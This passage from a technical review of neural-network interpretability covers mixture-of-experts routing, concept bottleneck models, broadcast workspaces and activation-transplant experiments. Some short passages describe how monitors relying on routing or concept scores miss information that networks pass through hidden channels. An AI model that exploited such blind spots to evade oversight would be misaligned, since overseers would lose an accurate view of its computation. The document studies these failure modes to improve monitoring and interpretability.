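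Across six models, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6%. On CounterFact, which tests whether an edit can replace one fact with another, the success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. Large changes in behaviour evidently don't require different routing. Zhang and colleagues also found that routing depends mainly on the topic of a request. Changing how a model responded to a coding or translation request altered its routing far less than switching between coding and translation did.

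These results limit what routing can explain, but they don't contradict the steering experiments, because two channels can both influence a network's answer. The blind part of the activation is also much larger, so it offers more room for an edit. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same behaviour and model, with edits of similar strength.

### Networks that learn equally well with different routes

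Training experiments also challenge the importance of routing. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small language models of 76 to 84 million parameters with different routing designs and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Five designs, which differed for instance in whether experts process a token all at once or in several steps, reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. In one run each, fixed random routing reached 35.03 and assignment by a simple formula reached 36.04. An ordinary linear router did best, at 32.76, but had over five times as many routing parameters.

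So a network can learn almost as well with an untrained router. But during training, the experts in each of these networks adapted to the tokens that its routing scheme sent them. The result may not hold for tokens rerouted after training, because a token may then reach an expert that never learned to handle it.

In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used experts so small that each reads one direction and writes one direction. Steering towards an expert that promotes time words such as "before" and "after" raised their probability by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking one time expert lowered their probability by 33.7% on prompts about time, and blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because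 each token uses only about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert was probably not in use.

When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered towards two experts at once, the result was more predictable if the experts were in different layers. A time expert and a number expert in different layers each kept most of their separate effects. When a time expert and a geographic expert were in the same layer, steering towards both reduced the effect on time words from 567% to 41%, because steering towards either expert also changed the scores of every other expert in that layer.

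### What routing patterns reveal

A model already computes its router scores, so recording them adds little computation. One simple signal is the entropy of the routing probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly across experts. With four experts, equal probabilities give 1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Wang and colleagues found that router confidence was lower when the words of a text were shuffled or reversed, so low confidence may be a sign of unusual input.

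Expert-selection entropy is a weak signal of whether a realistic question is unfamiliar. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that it distinguished unfamiliar questions from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Routers modified to estimate their own uncertainty reached 0.84 on medical questions, but were hardly better than the plain router on easy science questions.

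Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used a small classifier to detect invented content from router entropy and other signals, such as how much the selected experts' outputs disagree and how evenly the model has used its experts so far. Its AUROC reached 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens. The classifier also received attention patterns and activations that any transformer provides, so these scores don't measure how well routing signals work alone.

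Routing records probably reveal more about a text's topic than about how the model will respond to it. If a model can respond quite differently along nearly the same route, a monitor that looks only at routes will miss the difference. Routing during the prompt is also a poor guide to the answer, since Wang and colleagues found that unrelated prompts can activate almost the same experts until the model starts to generate text. They also cite security research showing that expert usage can leak information about users' queries, so routing records can be a privacy risk.

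## Models with a layer of human-readable concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose what one of its channels will carry before training, whereas researchers can only work out what an attention head or a router sends after training. One module predicts named concepts, such as "has a red wing", and a second module receives only those concepts and predicts the answer from them. A person can read the concepts and correct them. (Claude's J-space also contains readable words, but nobody trained Claude to put them there.) However, the second module can learn to use information that the concept names don't describe, and changing a concept to its correct value can then make the answer worse.

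### Predicting concepts before the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a model of this kind. A concept predictor $g$ maps an input $x$ to concept scores $\hat c$, and a label predictor $f$ maps the scores to an answer $\hat y$:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

The training data must include the true concepts $c$ as well as the true answer $y$. If $L_C$ is the error in the concepts and $L_Y$ the error in the answer, there are three ways to train the modules:

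- Independent training minimises $L_C(g(x), c)$ and $L_Y(f(c), y)$ separately, so $f$ learns from true concepts.
- Sequential training first trains $g$ in the same way, then minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$ with $g$ fixed, so $f$ learns from predicted concepts.
- Joint training minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ over both modules, where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers labeled every bird of a species with the features that annotators had recorded for most birds of that species.

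| Training | X-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it raised the error rate on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched those in training, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of them, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model.

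### Correcting a concept

Suppose a label predictor $f$ averages the scores of two concepts, joint narrowing and bone spurs, each graded from 0 to 3. A patient has narrowing of 2 and no spurs, so the right answer is 1. The concept predictor mistakes an artefact for a spur and scores both concepts 2, so the answer is 2. If a radiologist sets the spur score to 0, the answer becomes (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The correction changes one number, and anyone who knows $f$ can calculate its effect beforehand.

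Koh and colleagues simulated such an expert by copying true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others before any corrections but best after all ten, because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. A joint model with a low $\lambda$ (0.01) got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts.

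On birds, corrections improved the independent and sequential models but not the main joint model, although that model was the most accurate without corrections. Its label predictor took unbounded scores as input rather than probabilities, so the researchers had to choose which scores would stand for "yes" and "no". They used the 95th and 5th percentiles of the scores seen in training. A version that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but misidentified 22.4% of birds, compared with 19.9% for the main joint model. In these simulations, the researchers assumed that the expert never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

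### How a correct score can carry a hidden message

Leakage occurs when concept scores contain information about the answer that the true concepts don't. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate it with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both features, so the true concepts are useless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the label predictor computes 100 × (fur − tail) and answers "cat" if the result is positive:

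| Animal | Fur | Tail | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.97 | +2 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.99 | −2 | Dog |
| Dog, fur corrected to 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | +1 | Cat |
| Dog, both corrected to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Tie |

Every concept score is correct when rounded, and the model's final answers are all correct. But the first module also passes information to the second through the second decimal place of the scores. When a person confirms that the dog has fur, they overwrite some of this information, and a correct answer becomes wrong.

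Joint training encourages such codes because they lower the error in the answer and hardly affect the error in the concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, detected this by training X-ray models with only one concept each. The true value of a single concept predicted the grade with an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have contained much more information than the concept. Sequential models predicted the grade about as well as the true concept did, or slightly better.

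Leakage can also occur when the networks are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. A second network then used the two probabilities from the first to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The true label for both concepts was always "no", so the labels alone allowed only 50% accuracy, yet the second network reached 69%. Each probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, "four" and "not four", and that distance differs between a nine and a zero. The second network learned to use this information, although the first was not trained to provide it.

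### Yes-or-no concepts and a side channel

Havasi and colleagues' remedy begins with hard concepts, which are either yes or no. The label predictor is trained on the true concepts and never receives a probability, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals. To make a prediction, the model samples many yes-or-no lists from the predicted probabilities and averages the resulting answers.

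This can lose information about how concepts relate to each other, as well as information missing from the concept list. Ordinary concept predictors treat concepts as independent, so they may predict both "fur" and "scales" for one animal. An autoregressive predictor avoids this by predicting concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. Because the concept list may also lack something the answer depends on, the researchers added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which the user can switch off when an answer has to rest on named concepts alone.

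| Model for birds | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model almost never got every concept right for an image, though Koh and colleagues' model with the same $\lambda$ got only 3.1% of individual concepts wrong. Joint training may spread small errors over nearly every image. Corrections steadily improved the hard models but quickly damaged the joint ones. Corrections still worked when the researchers withheld some concepts and added the side channel. The autoregressive bird model took about five times as long to train as the joint one.

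A side channel doesn't help in every design. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to a jointly trained model that lacked one of three concepts, and the score did not reliably capture the missing concept. They also found that a large enough set of yes-or-no concepts can leak information, even when the concepts are random and meaningless.

### Accuracy with an incomplete list

Strictly preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) trained models to identify birds using only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of birds, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage is benign if the unnamed numbers carry information the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in its score. To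 encourage this, training also penalises the model's error when every concept is replaced with its true value. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved models that had previously not responded to corrections.

People rarely correct every concept, though, and partial corrections can make the answer worse even without leakage. In the knee example, suppose the concept predictor outputs 1 for both narrowing and spurs, when the correct values are 2 and 0. The answer is still 1, because the errors cancel. Correcting only the spurs changes it to 0.5, and correcting the narrowing as well brings it back to 1.

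Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often correcting concepts makes a model worse. They trained bird-classification models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts, each with an unnamed side channel, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average error measure by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 slightly lowered it, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. The largest such rise in error averaged 0.0054.

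Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty. During training they pick a random set of corrected concepts $S$ and one more concept $i$, and penalise any increase in the error $\ell$ caused by the extra correction:

$$\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right).$$

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst rise to 0.0004, with accuracy still around 78%. Harmful corrections remained common but became much milder. Averaging results over many orders can hide these harmful corrections. For instance, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that accuracy rises smoothly with each corrected group of concepts, but the curve is an average over random selections.

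### Choosing what to correct

An expert with little time needs to know which concept to check first. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares choosing at random with choosing the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. However, the most uncertain concept may have little effect on the answer. If a concept at 0.5 has a weight of 0.01, correcting it changes the result by only 0.005. A concept at 0.8 with a weight of 0.9 would be more useful to check, because correcting it to 1 would change the result by 0.18 and correcting it to 0 would change it by 0.72.

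The paper also compares ways of setting the corrected value, such as 0 or 1, the softer 0.05 or 0.95, and percentiles like those Koh and colleagues used. Softer values don't remove a private code. In the cat and dog example, setting "fur" to 0.95 would make the model call every cat a dog.

### Concept layers in language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with a concept layer just before its output step. The layer splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

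$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each $k_i$ is the strength of a named concept and $K_i$ is its direction. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strengths and directions of a larger number of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. There are over 33,000 named concepts, and another model labelled the training text with them. Since the output step is linear, the score of any token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. Changing a $k_i$ while holding the rest fixed is the same as adding a steering vector with a trained label.

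This is a much looser bottleneck than Koh and colleagues' design. The three parts always add up to the original activation, so no information is withheld from the output. Training only discourages the model from relying on the remainder and from repeating named concepts in the unnamed ones. It does the former by randomly dropping the remainder. The layer's position also limits what an edit can do. Changing "spider" to "ant" in Claude worked because later layers retrieved the new number of legs. Steerling-8B has no later layers to do this, so an edit can affect further reasoning only through the text the model writes.

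Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer reduces performance slightly, and that the reduction doesn't grow with the amount of computation used in training. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The layer's usefulness for correcting mistakes is less certain. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) overwrote concept strengths in Steerling-8B and tested other methods on an ordinary model. It concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

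### Measured leakage in current designs

One common measure, which *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses, compares how much the predicted and true versions of a concept reveal about the answer:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I(\text{predicted score},\ \text{answer}) - I(\text{true label},\ \text{answer})}{H(\text{answer})}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and negative results count as zero. In the cat and dog example, the leakage is 1 because the predicted "fur" score fully determines the answer, while the true label carries no information about it.

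*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found average leakage of 0.052 in a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 in a concept embedding model and 0.108 in a probabilistic one, from one training run each. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so low leakage is not evidence that a model uses the concept channel.

Concept embedding models have a similar problem because they represent each concept as a vector but show the user only a score. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that one such model identified 76.9% of birds, while a classifier given only its scores identified 69.7%. Wrong corrections are a useful test for such bypasses. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that rely more on the concept channel gain more from true corrections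 and lose more from false ones.

### Whether training can fix a concept's meaning

Hard concepts and independent training can stop the label predictor from learning a private code, but they don't ensure that the concept predictor outputs "red wing" because it has detected a red wing. This is especially doubtful with the bird data, where every image of a species has the same concept labels. A network can recognise the species from any clue and then output that species' usual features, including any not visible in the photograph. Havasi and colleagues' best model got every concept right in 81.4% of images and the species right in 81.7%, as one would expect if it worked this way.

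Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels matched the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of concepts. The best classifier given each photograph's original annotations identified just 37.5% of species. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but models that exceed 70% are probably using much more than the named features.

The researchers then restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image. This reduced the accuracy a classifier could reach from the scores from 72% to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and to 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Even so, when they trained on species labels, the scores for body features peaked near the body in only 18% of cases, while the scores for head features peaked near the head in 80%. The head had become a substitute for the other parts because it identifies the species well. Training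 on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figure for the tail was still only 8%.

Blurring the relevant body part directly tests any model's concepts. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the matching concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the changed predictions.

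## Trained modules that share a broadcast channel

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the channel should carry. Other designers build separate modules and a channel between them but let training determine the messages. The usual reason for such designs, given in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), is that a network that stores knowledge in small, fairly independent pieces may be able to recombine them in new situations. An experimenter can list every route between the modules of such a network and still not know what the messages contain.

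### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, divided a recurrent network into modules, each with its own weights and its own running state. Each time step has four stages:

1. Every module compares its state with the current input and with a dummy input made of zeros.
2. The few modules that give the real input the most attention become active. The others keep their states unchanged.
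3. Each active module updates its state using its own weights.
4. Each active module reads from all the modules, including inactive ones, through attention.

One test was to read ten digits, wait through a stretch of blank input and then reproduce the digits. The networks trained with 50 blank steps, and the researchers tested them with 200. The modular network still made no errors, while the prediction error (cross-entropy) of a standard recurrent network, the LSTM, rose from 0 to about 4. The researchers also trained versions that lacked one part of the design. The ranges cover different numbers of modules:

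| Version | Error with 50 blanks | Error with 200 blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No communication between modules | 0.2 to 3.3 | 0.56 to 5.0 |
| No competition for the input | 0.0 | 0.2 to 2.9 |

So the modules needed to communicate even to learn the original task, whereas competition mattered only for the longer gap.

The division of labour between modules was sometimes hard to interpret. In a task with bouncing balls, Goyal and colleagues gave each module its own strip of the image. Early in training, the active modules were those whose strips contained balls, but this pattern weakened as the network's predictions improved.

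### A workspace with limited room

In that design, every active module can read from every other module. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced these pairwise links with a small set of shared memory slots, modelled on the global workspace theory of consciousness. If the rows of $M$ are the slots and the rows of $R$ are the modules' states, the modules write to the workspace by

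$$M \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(MW^q)(RW^e)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) RW^v,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key and the $W$ matrices are learned. Each slot takes a weighted average of what the modules offer. The weights add up to 1, so a module can gain influence over a slot only if others lose it. In a stricter version, only the few highest-scoring modules can write. Every module then reads from the slots through attention and adds the result to its state. With 100 modules and 8 slots, writing and reading take 1,600 comparisons instead of the 10,000 needed for all pairs.

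On another task with bouncing balls, the number of slots strongly affected how well the network kept different balls apart. It scored 0.276 without a workspace, 0.154 with two slots, 0.915 with five and 0.351 with ten. A limited channel can therefore help, but one that is too narrow can be worse than none. The gains were smaller elsewhere. In tracking a hidden object through a video, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.3%, about as much as results varied between runs.

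Goyal and colleagues also tested simpler alternatives to the shared workspace on questions about the shapes in an image. Resetting the workspace at every layer slowed learning, and replacing it with two rounds of ordinary attention lowered accuracy. As in the earlier work, these ablations compare networks trained with and without a component, so they show that the component helps training but not what a trained network sends through it.

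### Four rounds of messages

To answer that question, He and Wu built AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It is the trained network used in the football example, and it has four modules. One can read only records of who holds what, such as "The holder of football is Jeff." Another can read only records of where people are, such as "Jeff is in the room." The other two have no records and only compete for the channel.

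The network computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In each round, a module with records forms a query from the question, its own state and the latest broadcast, and looks up matching records. It then updates its state and writes a message $p$ of 640 numbers. The broadcast for the next round is a weighted average of the modules' messages:

$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi_e^r\, p_e^r.$$

The weights $\pi$ come from a learned competition that includes an empty message, so the network can send almost nothing. Every module receives the same broadcast.

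For the question "Where is the football?", the receiver is the module that holds the location records. The output depends on this module's final state and last lookup and has no direct connection to the broadcast, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver. He and Wu trained the network on final answers alone, without specifying what the messages should contain.

### Relay or recombination

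The module that has the information about who holds the football could send the name "Jeff", and the receiver could combine it with its own information to find where Jeff is. Alternatively, the message could already contain "room", and the receiver would only relay it. The sender cannot read the location records, but relaying is possible in principle because the location module could broadcast them in an earlier round.

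Both computations give the right answer and fail without the channel, so neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish them. An ordinary transplant, where the donor differs only in who holds the football and Bill is in the hospital in both inputs, cannot distinguish them either.

He and Wu therefore change the donor's locations as well. In the recipient, Jeff has the football in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor, Bill has the football in the kitchen. Each explanation now predicts a different answer:

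| What the receiver does with the transplanted message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

Request-patching used the same idea when a model answered "Paris" after a transplant from a story about London. He and Wu also tested the transplant on networks whose computation they already knew. They built two small networks that could only relay and two designed to recombine. The result matched the known computation in all 4,096 cases.

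### What the transplants showed

The four main AFGW models correctly answered 98% of questions that need both sets of records. Turning the channel off lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, to between 21% and 27%, which is about what guessing among four places would achieve. The best possible predictor with only the receiver's records would have scored 46% to 53%, because some answers are more likely than others in the test set. The networks therefore depended on the channel more than the design required.

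Transplanting one message produced the recombined answer, like "hospital" in the example, in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the transplant. Only 1.0% of outputs matched the donor's answer. Transplanting the last round's message, which no module reads, changed nothing.

He and Wu next tested whether the message changes what the receiver looks up or alters the receiver's state directly. They kept the transplanted message but restored the receiver's original queries for its last lookup, which brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and installed the queries that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the transplant's output, again in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93% of the transplant's effect in place.

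The message therefore works by redirecting the receiver's lookup from Jeff's record to Bill's. The queries also specify a particular person. When a second donor gave the football to someone else, installing the resulting queries produced the answer for that person in 572 of 586 cases.

The last test used a variant with three receivers, which held people's locations, colours and access rights. After a single transplant, each of the three gave its own recombined answer in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the transplant. The 84% rate is close to the best one could expect, because the networks answered all three questions correctly in only 85% of cases without intervention.

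It is usually difficult to edit a shared message for only one receiver, because all the receivers read it. Here an experimenter can avoid the problem by changing one receiver's queries instead of the message. When He and Wu did this, the other two receivers' answers stayed exactly the same.

### The same accuracy from different computations

A network with a broadcast channel may not use it to communicate between modules. He and Wu trained two similar models in which one module could read all the records and the output could read the workspace directly. Both models answered every test question correctly. Zeroing everything the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing the broadcast with a donor's changed no answers. The module that could read all the records was combining the facts by itself. Hiding the workspace from the output reduced the number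 of correct answers by 405, so the workspace stored results for the output rather than carrying information between modules.

Training data can also determine whether a network relays or recombines. In another pair of models, which had the same design and starting weights, the sender could read both sets of records. For one model, He and Wu randomised the receiver's records during training, so only the sender could work out the answer. Both models had intact records at test time.

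| Test, out of 512 cases | Receiver's records randomised in training | Receiver's records intact in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct answers with the channel off | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary transplant gives the donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-answer transplant gives the donor's answer | 511 | 0 |
| Three-answer transplant gives the recombined answer | 0 | 512 |

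The ordinary transplants used a separate set of 512 cases. Only the three-answer transplant shows that one model relays and the other recombines. An experimenter who tried to change a person's name in the relaying model's messages would be looking for information the receiver doesn't use.

Randomising the receiver's records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four more models relay in most cases. Without any randomisation, the receiver still did the last step in models whose sender could have worked out the whole answer. Knowing what each module can read is therefore not enough to predict which one does each step. Similarly, the design of a concept bottleneck with leakage doesn't determine what information its scores carry.

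### When a second route hides the first

AFGW has only one route between its modules, whereas large networks usually have many. He and Wu therefore added a direct connection between the two modules that have records and switched off the broadcast in half the training examples, so the network had to learn to work without it. The two resulting models answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly.

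| Change to the broadcast | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost when set to zero | 22 | 6 |
| Correct answers lost when replaced with one from another input | 96 | 84 |
| Outputs moved to the recombined answer by a transplant | 76 | 134 |
| Outputs moved to the recombined answer by random noise | 3 | 2 |

The transplant shows that the networks use the broadcast, even though zeroing it does little harm. Training had prepared the networks for a broadcast of zeros, while a broadcast from another input does more harm because it contains plausible but wrong information. Zeroing measured whether the networks could do without the channel, not whether they normally rely on it.

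In these models, the query test shows where a message takes effect but not which route it took. Restoring the receiver's queries also cancelled the effect of transplants through the direct connection, because both routes influence the same lookup.

Other channel designs gave similar results but differed in how much an experimenter had to change. In two models with a slot-based workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues, transplanting one message gave the recombined answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases. Transplanting the messages from all three usable rounds raised these counts to 432 and 416, about as often as the models answered such questions correctly on their own. In AFGW models with fixed, equal weights instead of a learned competition, transplanting one message was also less effective than usual, but transplanting three was enough. Recombination therefore does not require competition,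 although competition makes the channel easier to edit by concentrating the information in one message.

### From a small network to a large one

A model organism is a small system built to make a phenomenon easy to study, named by analogy with the fruit fly in biology. AFGW's main advantage is that He and Wu know every route and can calculate the right answer for any combination of facts, which is enough to disprove general rules. For example, the relaying and recombining models show that high accuracy and a large loss under ablation do not imply recombination. A larger network could also have both without recombining.

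AFGW can't show which computation is common in large models. Its inputs are short sentences in a fixed form, its modules have strictly separate records, and it clears its internal states after every token. It still worked on worlds twice as large as those in training, where transplants gave the recombined answer in 973 of 1,024 cases. But nobody has a comparable list of modules and routes for a large language model.

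The method requires only part of the full list. An experimenter has to know where a message is, construct facts that give three different answers and, for the query test, find where the receiver reads. He and Wu tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained model. The model first answered a question about who owned something. A second prompt then listed people's locker codes and asked for the code of the person just named. The researchers replaced the early-layer activation at that name with one from a donor.

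The recombined answer, which pairs the donor's owner with the recipient's code, appeared in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, restoring the original attention weights at the answer position cancelled the effect, and installing the changed weights reproduced it. Random changes to the weights passed both tests in 2 of the 72 cases.

The effect is weaker than in AFGW, probably because the model can find the owner in other ways. When the researchers removed what later positions could read from the name, the model still answered 69 of 128 questions correctly, down from 100. The researchers also knew where the channel was, because they had designed the task around it. The experiment shows that the tests can work in an ordinary transformer, but finding an unknown channel is a separate problem. He and Wu suggest trying the tests on workspace-like signals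 such as Claude's J-space.

### Activations the network never meets

Any of these interventions could mislead if it creates an activation that no real input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's activations for one category always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible. Replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though the network produced both numbers itself.

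Such an activation may be harmless if the difference lies along directions that later layers ignore. It can also produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that answers A if any of three units is active and B otherwise. For an activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, the units compute

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
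u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

Each category has two natural activations. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show what happens when it is added to each B activation:

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
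| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering works both times. But in the first case it works only through $u_3$, which no natural input activates, so we learn nothing from the success about how the network normally reaches A. Activating $u_3$ can also have side effects. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts, but in others a context signal normally too weak to matter changes the answer to a third category, C. An experimenter who tested only the first kind of context would miss this.

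Grant and colleagues found that three common methods move activations away from their natural range in real models, including transplants in trained subspaces and steering with a difference of averages. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate earlier results. For trained subspaces, they propose adding a penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended content. In a small artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the success rate. It makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

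Large steering vectors are a particular concern. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examined one task each in a Qwen and a Llama model. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two conditions. Vectors about as long as the natural change had little effect. The large vectors evidently pushed the models towards an answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it.

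Automatic checks are still crude. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, flags activations more than 2 standard units from the average. It classifies them as harmful if they also produce at least 10% of the original difference in output. But in a bell-shaped distribution with $n$ independent directions, the typical distance from the average is about $\sqrt{n}$, or 8 for 64 directions. Without rescaling, a threshold of 2 would then flag almost every natural activation. A valid transplant should also produce a large effect.

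AFGW allows a more direct check. Its transplanted messages come from real runs, but combining natural parts can still give an unnatural whole, as with the circle. To test for this, He and Wu could run the network normally on facts in which Bill holds the football and is in the hospital. The transplant gave the same output as this ordinary run in 2,021 of 2,048 cases, including at least 31 where the ordinary run was wrong. Matching answers don't prove that the internal computation is the same, but a hidden pathway would be unlikely to reproduce the network's usual mistakes. Experimenters can make the same comparison in larger models whenever they can write an input in which the transplanted facts are true.

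## Planners that instruct robot controllers

In He and Wu's networks, one module looks up a fact and passes it to another. Many robots and game-playing agents instead have one module that models the world or plans and another that acts. If the first module sends the plan to the second as a short sentence, a person can replace that sentence while the robot is moving, without a probe or a donor input.

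### A world model and a small controller

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent that drives a simulated car. A vision part compresses each video frame into 32 numbers, $z$. A memory part, which is a recurrent network, predicts the next $z$ and keeps a running state $h$. The controller then computes the steering, acceleration and braking from both:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c.$$

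The vision and memory parts have about 4.8 million parameters and learned from 10,000 random drives. The controller has 867 parameters and is the only part that learned from the score.

| Signal and controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| $z$ only | 632 ± 251 |
| $z$ only, with an extra layer in the controller | 788 ± 141 |
| $z$ and $h$ | 906 ± 21 |

The task counts as solved at a score of 900. Adding $h$ helped more than giving the controller more computation for processing $z$. With $z$ alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, probably because a single frame contains little information about what comes next.

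These scores compare controllers trained on different signals, so they don't show what editing a signal would do. The immediate effect of an edit would be easy to calculate, since adding $\delta$ to the signal changes the action by $W_c\delta$. Finding the $\delta$ that means "the road bends left" is harder. Ruthenis expected the world model's channels to be among the most promising to study, but this experiment didn't test that. The module boundaries also changed in later systems such as the Dreamer family of agents, which trains vision and memory together as one part, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

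### Replacing an instruction while the robot works

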